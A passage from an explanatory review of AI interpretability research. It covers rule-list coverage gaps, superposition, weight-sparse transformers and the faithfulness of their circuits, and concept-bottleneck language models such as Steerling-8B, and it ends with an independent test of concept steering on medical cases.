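Gaps in coverage between groups were usually largest when the rules made the decision for between a quarter and three quarters of all people. This is partly because very low or very high coverage limits how much two equally large groups can differ. At 50% coverage, the rules could cover all of one group and none of the other, but at 90% the gap can't exceed 20 percentage points. This limit doesn't hold for a small group, since a model can cover 90% of all people and still leave out an entire group that makes up the other 10%.

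The researchers then modified the two CORELS-based methods to cap the gap. Whenever the search finds a new best list of rules, it checks the gap and discards the list if the gap exceeds the cap. With a cap of 0.05, the gaps also shrank on new cases. Accuracy hardly changed, and the lists grew only slightly longer.

The cap often made the results fairer, although the algorithm did not aim for this. On COMPAS, tightening the cap from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the average gender gap in true positive rates from about 0.25 to 0.18 for one method at its highest level of coverage. The improvement was smaller or inconsistent at other levels and on other data, so a developer who wants equal true positive rates should still require them directly.

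The cap did nothing about arbitrariness for individuals. If f is the share of the nearly equally accurate models whose rules cover a certain person, Jabbar Zare and colleagues define

arbitrariness = 1 − 2 |f − 1/2|

A person covered by 90% of the models has an arbitrariness of 0.2. A person covered by half of them has the maximum of 1, because whether they get a readable decision depends entirely on which model the developer picked. The cap applies only to group totals, so two models can each cover half of the women and half of the men and still cover completely different people.

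It is also uncertain how much coverage benefits the people who get it. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether more coverage improves understanding. In their example, two of the three rules predict no reoffending, so many of the people with a readable decision have little reason to contest it, while the random forest decides for most of those who might want to.

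Medina-Olivares and colleagues compute everyone's score as the sum of a readable linear part and a neural network's correction, so people aren't divided into two classes. The method removes from the network's output any effects that the linear part could express, which keeps those effects in the readable part. During training, a penalty pushes the whole distribution of scores in one group towards that of the other, so the result depends less on a particular threshold.

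In a simulation where the true relationship was linear, the readable part accounted for at least 98% of the variation in scores. Strengthening the fairness penalty mainly shrank the coefficient of the one input that the researchers had made unequal between the groups, so a reader could see what the penalty had changed. In a more complicated simulation, the readable part accounted for only about 44% to 56% of the variation, so everyone's score was still partly readable, but about half of what moved it was hidden in the black-box part.

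## Why these methods have not reached large neural networks

The interpretable models in the earlier sections mostly work on tables with tens of columns. A large language model takes text as input and computes its output with billions of weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its neurons. Nobody has found a way to make the whole computation as readable as a score sheet. There are several obstacles, and removing one can make another worse.

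### Inputs without a fixed meaning

Unlike the number of prior offences, a pixel has no fixed meaning. If the camera moves slightly, a pixel that showed part of a face may show part of the wall behind it. A rule about that pixel would explain nothing, even if it predicted well.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token usually means more than a pixel, but its effect depends on the words around it. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" contain the same words, so a model that adds up points for each word gives both reviews the same score. Adding terms for pairs of words doesn't help, because both reviews also contain the same pairs. A model with a separate column for each position could tell the reviews apart, but one extra word at the start would push every other word into a different column.

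A readable model of images or text needs input variables that mean something to people. A neural network usually computes those variables, so the model still depends on a part that people can't readily interpret.

### Too many combinations to search

CORELS and SLIM can prove that a small model is the best of its kind because they can rule out all the alternatives. A large network has far too many alternatives for this. A single 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, and the number of ways to choose which 0.1% of them to keep has about 14,400 digits. A network contains many such matrices, and the training algorithm also has to find the value of each weight it keeps.

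Developers instead use gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights slightly at each step to reduce the error. It works well, but it doesn't prove that no better solution exists. If the finished network is too complicated to understand, nobody can tell whether the task required that complexity or training missed a simpler solution.

Even much narrower versions of the problem are hard. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to rewrite one matrix of an existing network as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. They note that finding the best solution is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so they use an approximate method.

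### More features than neurons

A trained network might still be readable if each neuron stood for one thing, but in language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

For example, suppose two neurons have to represent three possible topics of a text:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
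|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a topic, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the number in that topic's row and adds the results. A text about cooking scores 1 for cooking and −0.5 for the other two topics, so a threshold at zero identifies it. If a text is about both cooking and law, the two neurons have values of 0.5 and 0.87, and both topics still score about 0.5. But a text about all three topics leaves both neurons at zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the topics rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because neuron 1 has the same value for law as for football.

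In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) deliberately produced superposition. They first trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its five layers had 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active could pass on a signal at a time. To test whether people could describe these neurons, they had another AI model write a description of each one and use it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing. They then trained a narrower, ordinary layer to imitate the sparse one, and each neuron in the narrower layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

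Superposition may be less of an obstacle for some purposes than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a computation in an ordinary language model as sparsely with the model's own neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate mixed features. However, a short list of neurons is easy to understand only if each neuron has a clear meaning.

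### Too many parts and no agreed measure

A large network might be hard to understand as a whole even if every part of it were readable. A person who spent one second on each of 10 million weights would need about 116 days without sleep. An additive model with 1,000 curves is already hard to take in, even though the reader only has to add the curves up. In a deep network, the output of one part is the input of the next, so nobody can judge a part's effect without following everything after it.

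Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace ordinary weights with curves that people can plot, but the number of curves can grow quickly with the number of inputs. In the theorem behind these networks, a function of n inputs needs n(2n + 1) inner curves and 2n + 1 outer ones, which makes 1,891 curves for 30 inputs. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and would need about 45 billion curves. Practical versions do not follow the theorem so literally, but according to a survey of interpretable language models by Gao, Meng and colleagues, they still tend to be slow and unstable to train, and to perform worse than standard networks as they grow.

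The survey also describes the lack of an accepted measure of interpretability as a central problem. Sparsity is the usual substitute, but it is an unreliable training target because a sparse network can still have neurons with several meanings.

### Hardware built for dense networks

Sparse networks also run inefficiently on the chips that developers use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, attributes this to how the chips multiply matrices. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix break up these blocks, so a developer must either let the Tensor Cores multiply mostly zeros or move the work to the slower units.

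Based on these speeds alone, the slower units would finish first once fewer than about 6% of the weights were non-zero. In practice, the OpenAI researchers found that the share had to be below 1%, because moving scattered numbers also takes time. Nvidia's chips support one regular kind of sparsity, with two zeros in every group of four weights, but this can at most double the speed.

Training is also a problem, because sparsity doesn't reduce all of the work. To decide which weights should be non-zero, the algorithm has to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error, including the weights that are currently zero, so this step takes as much computation in a sparse network as in a dense one. In total, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to use. A company that can barely afford to train its best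 model has a clear reason not to train a sparse equivalent.

### Architectures that make part of the computation readable

Some researchers have tried to make only part of a language model readable. Backpack models separate what a word can contribute from the context it appears in. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give each word 16 lists of numbers, called sense vectors, that are the same in every sentence. One of the vectors for "science" makes words such as "fiction" and "denial" more likely, and another favours "replication". At position i in a text, the model computes

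oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of the word at position j, and α is a weight that can't be negative. The result feeds directly into the prediction, so a person can see which words each vector promotes and can turn a vector down for all contexts at once. But the weights come from an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture of language models. The reader learns which senses the model used, but not why it chose them.

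The largest Backpack model in the study had 170 million parameters and predicted web text about as well as a 124-million-parameter transformer. On a test of English grammar, it scored 76.3%, compared with 81.9% for the transformer.

B-cos networks change the neurons themselves. An ordinary neuron's output depends partly on the angle between its inputs x and its weights w. A B-cos neuron makes the angle matter more:

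output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × (sign of the cosine)

With B = 2, an input with a cosine of 0.9 produces nine times, instead of three times, the output of an equally large input with a cosine of 0.3. *B-cos Networks* (2022) explains that a neuron reaches its maximum output only when its weights line up with the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task. These networks also leave out the constants that neurons normally add, so the calculation for any given input reduces to one weighted sum of the input's parts, which shows exactly how much each part contributed.

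The weights in this sum change with each input, so it explains a single decision, not the whole model. In *B-cos LM* (2025), Wang, Rao and colleagues converted existing language models into B-cos models, including BERT, a small model from 2018. Accuracy fell by about 1% on two tasks and by 4.2% on a third, classifying film reviews. *B-cosification* (2024) applies the method to CLIP, which matches images with text.

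Another approach divides a layer into many small networks, called experts, and trains a router to choose a few of them for each input. If each expert handles one subject, a person can follow the router's choices. Many large language models already use experts, but developers usually train the router to spread work evenly rather than sort it by meaning. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tests layers with up to 2,048 experts and finds that experts in image models become more specialised as their number grows. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that specialised experts in small artificial models are less active on arbitrary inputs but usually much more active when their own features are present.

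The language model MONET builds hundreds of thousands of experts from a compact set of parameters. Gao, Meng and colleagues write that this makes it more likely that some experts will be overloaded and others barely used. They conclude that researchers have tested most interpretable architectures only at small or moderate scale. One exception is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with named concepts, for which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that interpretability improves with scale.

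### Training a transformer with few connections

In the OpenAI study, researchers tried to make an entire language model easier to trace by removing most of its connections. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called residual channels, and updates them layer by layer. Some layers use neurons to process each token separately. Others, called attention layers, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of channels. The researchers wanted to limit each neuron to a few dozen connections so that the model could not spread one concept across many connections.

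They trained their models on Python code and repeated two steps:

1. Update the weights with a standard algorithm.
2. In each matrix, keep the weights that are furthest from zero and set all the others to zero.

Training keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix had the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −1.2 and only two could stay, training would keep 0.9 and −1.2. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the share it keeps, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is non-zero. Training also keeps only the largest quarter of the signals at each point in the model.

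To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to add to a variable defined earlier, using ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string.

For each task, they then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or attention channels, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. The researchers gave every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value from the training data, so it no longer responds to the input. An algorithm learned which nodes to switch off by minimising both the number of remaining nodes and the error on the task. The target error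 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At any given level of error, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit made the model much worse at that circuit's task, so the model depended on them.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the model has read the code `print("hello` and has to close the string. The circuit works as follows:

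1. The token that contains the opening quotation mark sets certain residual channels, which differ for single and double marks.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the token with the quotation mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from it to the end of the text.
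4. A positive signal makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a closing single mark more likely.

The third step depends on how attention works. The layer multiplies a number from the current token, called a query, by a number from each earlier token, called a key. The products determine how much weight each earlier token gets. With a query of 1 and made-up keys of 0 for "print", 6 for the quotation mark and 0 for "hello", the weights are proportional to e⁰, e⁶ and e⁰. The quotation mark therefore gets more than 99% of the weight, and the layer copies its signal almost unchanged.

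For another task, the researchers used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model must close a list with either one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens and checks whether the average is high. This suggests that long lists should cause mistakes. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. The full model did fail on long lists as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than the circuit's small size is.

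### How much of the model people can read

The researchers fully worked through circuits for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. They only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. Most of what the models compute remains unexplained.

Knowing which behaviour they were looking for also helped the researchers. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Someone might find this circuit by browsing the model. But the main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges, and the researchers think this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without examples of the task. An auditor looking for a problem that nobody has thought of yet would not have any examples.

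In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights did better on both counts, because training could choose from more possible connections and each neuron needed fewer of them. This suggests that larger models could be more capable and easier to interpret. However, the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge and says that training costs much more than usual.

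Gao, Rajaram and colleagues write that their models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They see the models mainly as research tools, and hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If large and small models use similar circuits, researchers would know what to look for in the large ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that the results do not guarantee that the approach will work for more capable systems. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the study's first author, calls the need to train a special model a downside of the method, but says he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

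### Whether the circuits are real

A circuit can be small and easy to read and still misrepresent the model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits. But Drori also tested a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Training on stories should not teach a model this rule, yet the pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got the task right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the ordinary version of the task, with "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes. By choosing what to switch off, the algorithm can evidently build a circuit the model never used.

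Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. In these, a circuit can find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was also right for 81% of the sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. But many of the pruned circuits used the second name and failed on those sentences. An auditor who read one of these circuits would have been wrong about how the model used gender.

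Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. The experiments also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's set them to their average value. Using zero made the circuits smaller, but Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine one weight at a time instead of pruning. They set a weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have an AI model write a short rule describing those places. They test the rule on new text. The rule passes if turning the weight back on only where the rule applies restores at least 75% of the weight's effect, turning it on only where the rule doesn't apply restores at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The table shows how many of the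 sampled non-zero weights had a rule that reliably passed.

| Model | Share of weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes single weights easier to describe. The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture. But 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no short description that held up. Describing when a weight matters also doesn't explain what it does in those cases.

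### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Because sparse models need so much compute, researchers would like to use them to understand ordinary, dense models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges". At each layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's internal signals into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back. Training rewards accurate translations, and it also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and crosses to the other partway through.

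A researcher can then change a readable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In a test with four-layer models, the researchers changed the node that distinguishes single from double quotation marks to indicate that a string had opened with a single mark, when it had actually opened with a double one. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. The bridges also share a weakness with post-hoc explanations, because the sparse model may not match the dense one everywhere.

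Yan and colleagues do without a second model. They replace a matrix W in a trained network with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Researchers can switch these units on and off to look for circuits. The method matched the accuracy of competing methods with less than 1% of the data they used. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, but only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. With 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B is far larger than any of the weight-sparse models, but a circuit within one matrix covers only a small part of what the model does.

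Other methods change the model itself after ordinary training, so people study the same model they use. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) removes connections between tokens from models with up to seven billion parameters. The models kept about 0.4% of these connections and predicted text as well as before. This makes it easier to see where information comes from, but the neurons that process it remain just as hard to interpret.

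Limiting how many neurons are active, as Korznikov and colleagues did, may reduce accuracy less than removing weights. In their 35 small models, cutting the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 lowered accuracy about as much as making the layers 2.3 times wider raised it. For 14 of 15 further test sentences, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons that reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction. The median circuit had 12 neurons. They suggest that larger interpretable models may be possible without a loss of performance. But all of these models had five layers and were trained only on children's stories, so it is uncertain whether the same trade-off would hold for a model that has to write software or assess a loan application.

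## Language models that predict through named concepts

Sparse training is meant to make the connections inside a network readable. A concept bottleneck leaves most of the network as it is and makes the final step use named variables.

### The concept bottleneck

The survey of interpretable language models by Gao and colleagues credits Koh and others with formalising the concept bottleneck in 2020. A neural network φ turns an input x into a list of concept values c, each of which stands for something a person can recognise. A second function ψ, usually a simple weighted sum, predicts the outcome from those values alone:

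x → c = φ(x) → ŷ = ψ(c)

Every training case needs two kinds of label, one for the outcome and one for each concept. Training then minimises two losses, often added together:

L = (error in predicting the outcome) + λ × (error in predicting the concepts)

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to decide from chest X-rays who needs urgent care. The network assigns 0.9 to "fluid in the lungs" and 0.1 to "enlarged heart", and the second part computes a score of 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 − 2.5 = 0.4. If the score is in log-odds, the patient has a 60% chance of needing urgent care. A doctor who looks at the image and finds no fluid can set the first value to zero, which lowers the score to −2.3 and the chance to 9%.

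The second part of the model is as easy to read as a score sheet, but the first part is still an ordinary neural network. The doctor can check whether there is fluid but can't see how the network produced the 0.9.

### Leakage and side channels

A concept value can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that when an X-ray shows fluid, the network outputs 0.90 for men and 0.95 for women. A doctor would read both numbers as "yes", but the second part of the model can use the difference to treat men and women differently. Checking the list of concepts would not reveal this, because sex is not on it. Training both parts together encourages leakage, because hidden information that improves the final prediction lowers the total loss, while the concept loss is almost the same for 0.90 and 0.95.

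One remedy is to train the two parts separately and give the second part the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use such differences. But accuracy can still drop, because a fixed list of concepts leaves out information that matters for the outcome.

To recover the lost accuracy, researchers added side channels, which pass a list of unnamed numbers z to the second part along with the concepts, so that ŷ = ψ(c, z). This weakens the doctor's control, because setting the fluid concept to zero may have little effect on the prediction if z also contains evidence of fluid. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2025 language model called CB-LLM uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from its side channel. Concept embedding models take another approach and represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. This captures more nuance but seems to allow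 more leakage.

### How Guide Labs built a library of concepts

A general-purpose language model needs concepts for nearly everything people write about. Earlier concept lists for language models covered narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. In February 2026 Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, released Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 named concepts. Madsen and colleagues, the company's research team, describe how it derived them:

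1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages.
2. Have a language model tag each passage with its topics, purpose and style, which produced about 14 million different tags.
3. Group tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, and discard about 17,000 that the language model rated as incoherent.
4. Have the language model name and describe each remaining cluster, and merge near-duplicates.

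This process produced about 33,600 concepts, such as "Careers in sales and support". The company itself defined roughly 80 more for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to AI alignment. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts. The language model that had written the tags and concept names rated the smaller model's labels for new passages from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The average was 2.94, so a typical label was only moderately relevant. People who rated small samples of the original tags and concepts gave slightly higher scores than the language model did.

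To find out whether people understand the concepts, Madsen and colleagues ran a study in two phases. For each concept, they listed the words that occur unusually often in its passages, measured by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that makes up 0.5% of the words in passages about fire safety and 0.01% of all words has a lift of 50. In the first phase, nine people tried to name 100 concepts from their word lists alone. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

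In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. The language model evidently named the word lists at least as well as people did. But the study covered only about 0.1% of the library's concepts. The words also came from the training text, so the study did not test whether Steerling-8B uses a concept the way its name suggests.

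### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes by filling in blocks of 64 blanks. A transformer with 32 layers summarises each position in the text as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. In most language models, h goes directly to an output layer, which multiplies it by a list of weights W_y for each possible token y. The result is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

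h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the known concepts, the ones with names. The second, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. After base training, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at each position.

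For example, suppose a text reads "After two years at the bank, she applied for a", and the next word could be "loan" or "transfer". With invented numbers, the scores might be made up as follows:

| Contribution | "loan" | "transfer" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "consumer lending" | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Known concept "careers" | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| A discovered concept | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.6 |
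| Score | 4.0 | 2.2 |

"Loan" is about six times as likely as "transfer", because e^(4.0 − 2.2) ≈ 6. Without the contribution from "consumer lending", "loan" would score 2.0 and "transfer" 2.7, making "transfer" about twice as likely.

The decomposition is exact whatever the concepts are, because the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û. Even randomly chosen concept vectors would give an exact decomposition, just with a large residual, so exactness alone guarantees very little. Because the three parts add up to h, the output layer normally receives the same h as it would without the split. Unlike the bottleneck of 2020, this one does not block any information.

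### The losses that give the concepts their meaning

Training therefore has to make the concepts match their names and carry most of the prediction. It combines four losses.

The first is the ordinary error in predicting hidden tokens. The second compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage and not to particular tokens, so the model combines the concept's values at all positions t into the probability that it occurs at least once:

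P(concept c in passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − k_{c,t})

If a concept has values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss falls as this number approaches 1 for passages with the label and 0 for the others.

The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled known concepts. The fourth penalises correlation between k̂ and û so that the discovered concepts do not repeat what the known ones represent. Training also randomly switches off parts of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

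To limit leakage, the developers replaced the model's own concept values with the true labels during training, always at first and half of the time later. In tests on a smaller model, reducing this share to zero did not affect text prediction, but it made the concepts match their names less well. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes match the concept's name, and the average was only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 without the reduction. The developers still reduced the share to zero in the last phase of Steerling-8B's base training, because the true labels aren't available when people use the model. The concepts were well established by then, and the rating stayed at about 3.8.

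### How much passes through the named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contributions to its predictions come from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 87.6% for the base model. They calculate the share as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

This combines known and discovered concepts, so it does not show how much of a prediction passes through named concepts. There are three times as many discovered concepts as known ones, and the third loss trains them to capture whatever the known ones miss. A person can try to interpret a discovered concept from the tokens it promotes, but this means explaining it after training, which the named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

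Because the formula ignores signs, it can also understate the residual's contribution. Suppose the known concepts contribute +10 to a score, the discovered concepts −9, and the residual +1. The formula gives the concept module a 95% share, even though the residual accounts for half of the final score of 2.

The evidence on whether the model needs the residual is mixed. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier design without a residual and reported that models with and without concepts were about equally accurate. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They called the loss of ability large and persistent, and kept the residual. One possible reason the results differ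 is that the newer design restricts the discovered concepts to 256 dimensions to save memory. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

The concept library has a fixed size, so its share of the parameters falls as models grow. The share is about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be less than 1% in frontier models.

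To measure the effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without concepts. They found a small, fixed difference in how the models improve with compute, rather than a growing one. The loss of the models with concepts fell slightly faster as compute increased. They attribute this partly to the smallest models, which start at a disadvantage because the library uses up most of their parameters.

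The compute budgets in their main comparison run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although they describe these experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but they compare it with other developers' models, not with an identical model without concepts. The evidence for a fixed penalty from using concepts is therefore strong for small models, but for large ones the penalty is an extrapolation. Extrapolating from the small models did predict Steerling-8B's own loss reasonably well, giving 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72.

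The table shows average benchmark scores in percent. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B. The figures for the versions trained to follow instructions come from a newer edition of the report by Madsen and colleagues.

| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | Instruction-trained, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
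| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that the base model is within about 10% of the others on average. The other six models average 57.8, so the gap is six points, or 11%. After instruction training, the gap to the average grows to 12 points, or 26%. Both the concepts and the smaller training budget could contribute to the gap, and the table doesn't show how much is due to each. Even the best of these models is small by today's standards, so the results do not show that a frontier model with concepts would be competitive.

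The company also claims that its models become easier to understand as they grow. In its experiments, with more compute, the models detected known concepts more accurately, had less overlap between known and discovered concepts, drew more of each prediction from the concept module, and had concepts that better matched their names. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected concepts better and had less overlap between the known and discovered ones, while more data improved the match between concepts and their names.

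But more data did not always help in Steerling-8B's own training. The score for how well concepts matched their names peaked at nearly 4 out of 5 in the first third of the run and fell to 3.73 by the end. Known and discovered concepts also overlapped more after instruction training. All four measures concern the concept module, which ordinary models don't have, so they can't show whether the transformer that feeds it becomes easier or harder to understand.

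### What the transformer still hides

The decomposition covers only the last step of the computation. In an additive model, the curve for age depends on age alone, but in Steerling-8B the value of a concept can depend on every word in the text, through 32 layers that nobody can interpret. Suppose a bank used the model to assess letters from loan applicants, and the concept "financial risk" lowered one applicant's chances. The bank could see how much the concept contributed, but not whether the transformer had activated it because of her debts or her first name.

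Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They define inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specific questions about a model, not as "total mechanistic transparency". They require, among other things, that the concepts take part in the computation, that their contributions predict the effect of changing them, and that their descriptions are accurate. The known concepts largely meet this definition, although with an average match of 3.8 out of 5, some descriptions may be inaccurate. A reader who expects to follow the model from input to output, as with a score sheet, would not call it interpretable.

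The company partly answers the question about the first name by comparing the text with a version in which the words are blank, and estimating how much each word contributed to an output or a concept. Blanks are a natural baseline for this model because it saw them throughout training. The bank could learn from this that the name had raised the value of "financial risk", but not how it did so. The model can also retrieve similar passages from its training data, although Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these caused the output.

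They also argue that giving each concept its own vector avoids superposition. But almost 135,000 concept vectors share a 4,096-dimensional space, so many of them must overlap. Weight-sparse transformers address the layers that the concept module leaves unchanged, but they need much more compute.

The concepts are mostly topics. When someone asked the model whether to put all their savings into one stock, the main concepts behind part of its answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". From these, the user can learn what the answer is about, but little about why the model advised one thing rather than another.

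### Whether people can correct the model

In the 2020 design, a person can correct a prediction by changing a concept. Steerling-8B's equivalent is steering, which adds a concept's vector to the transformer's internal state to push the text towards that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts, using a language model to rate from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appeared and how fluent the text was. Before the last phase of training, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for fluency, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Training on steered examples raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06, but the text was still much less fluent than with a prompt.

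Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the results, carried out all of these evaluations. It also released the model's weights, so Basu, Patel and colleagues could test the model independently in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). They gave it 400 medical case descriptions, 144 of which involved a danger that needed attention, and tried to correct its mistakes by changing the concepts most associated with danger.

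The attempt failed. In the cases written by physicians, the model had missed 85 dangers and detected 47. Switching off the danger concepts, the most successful change to them, corrected 17 of the misses but lost 25 of the correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, a difference that was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues conclude that the changes merely disturbed the model.

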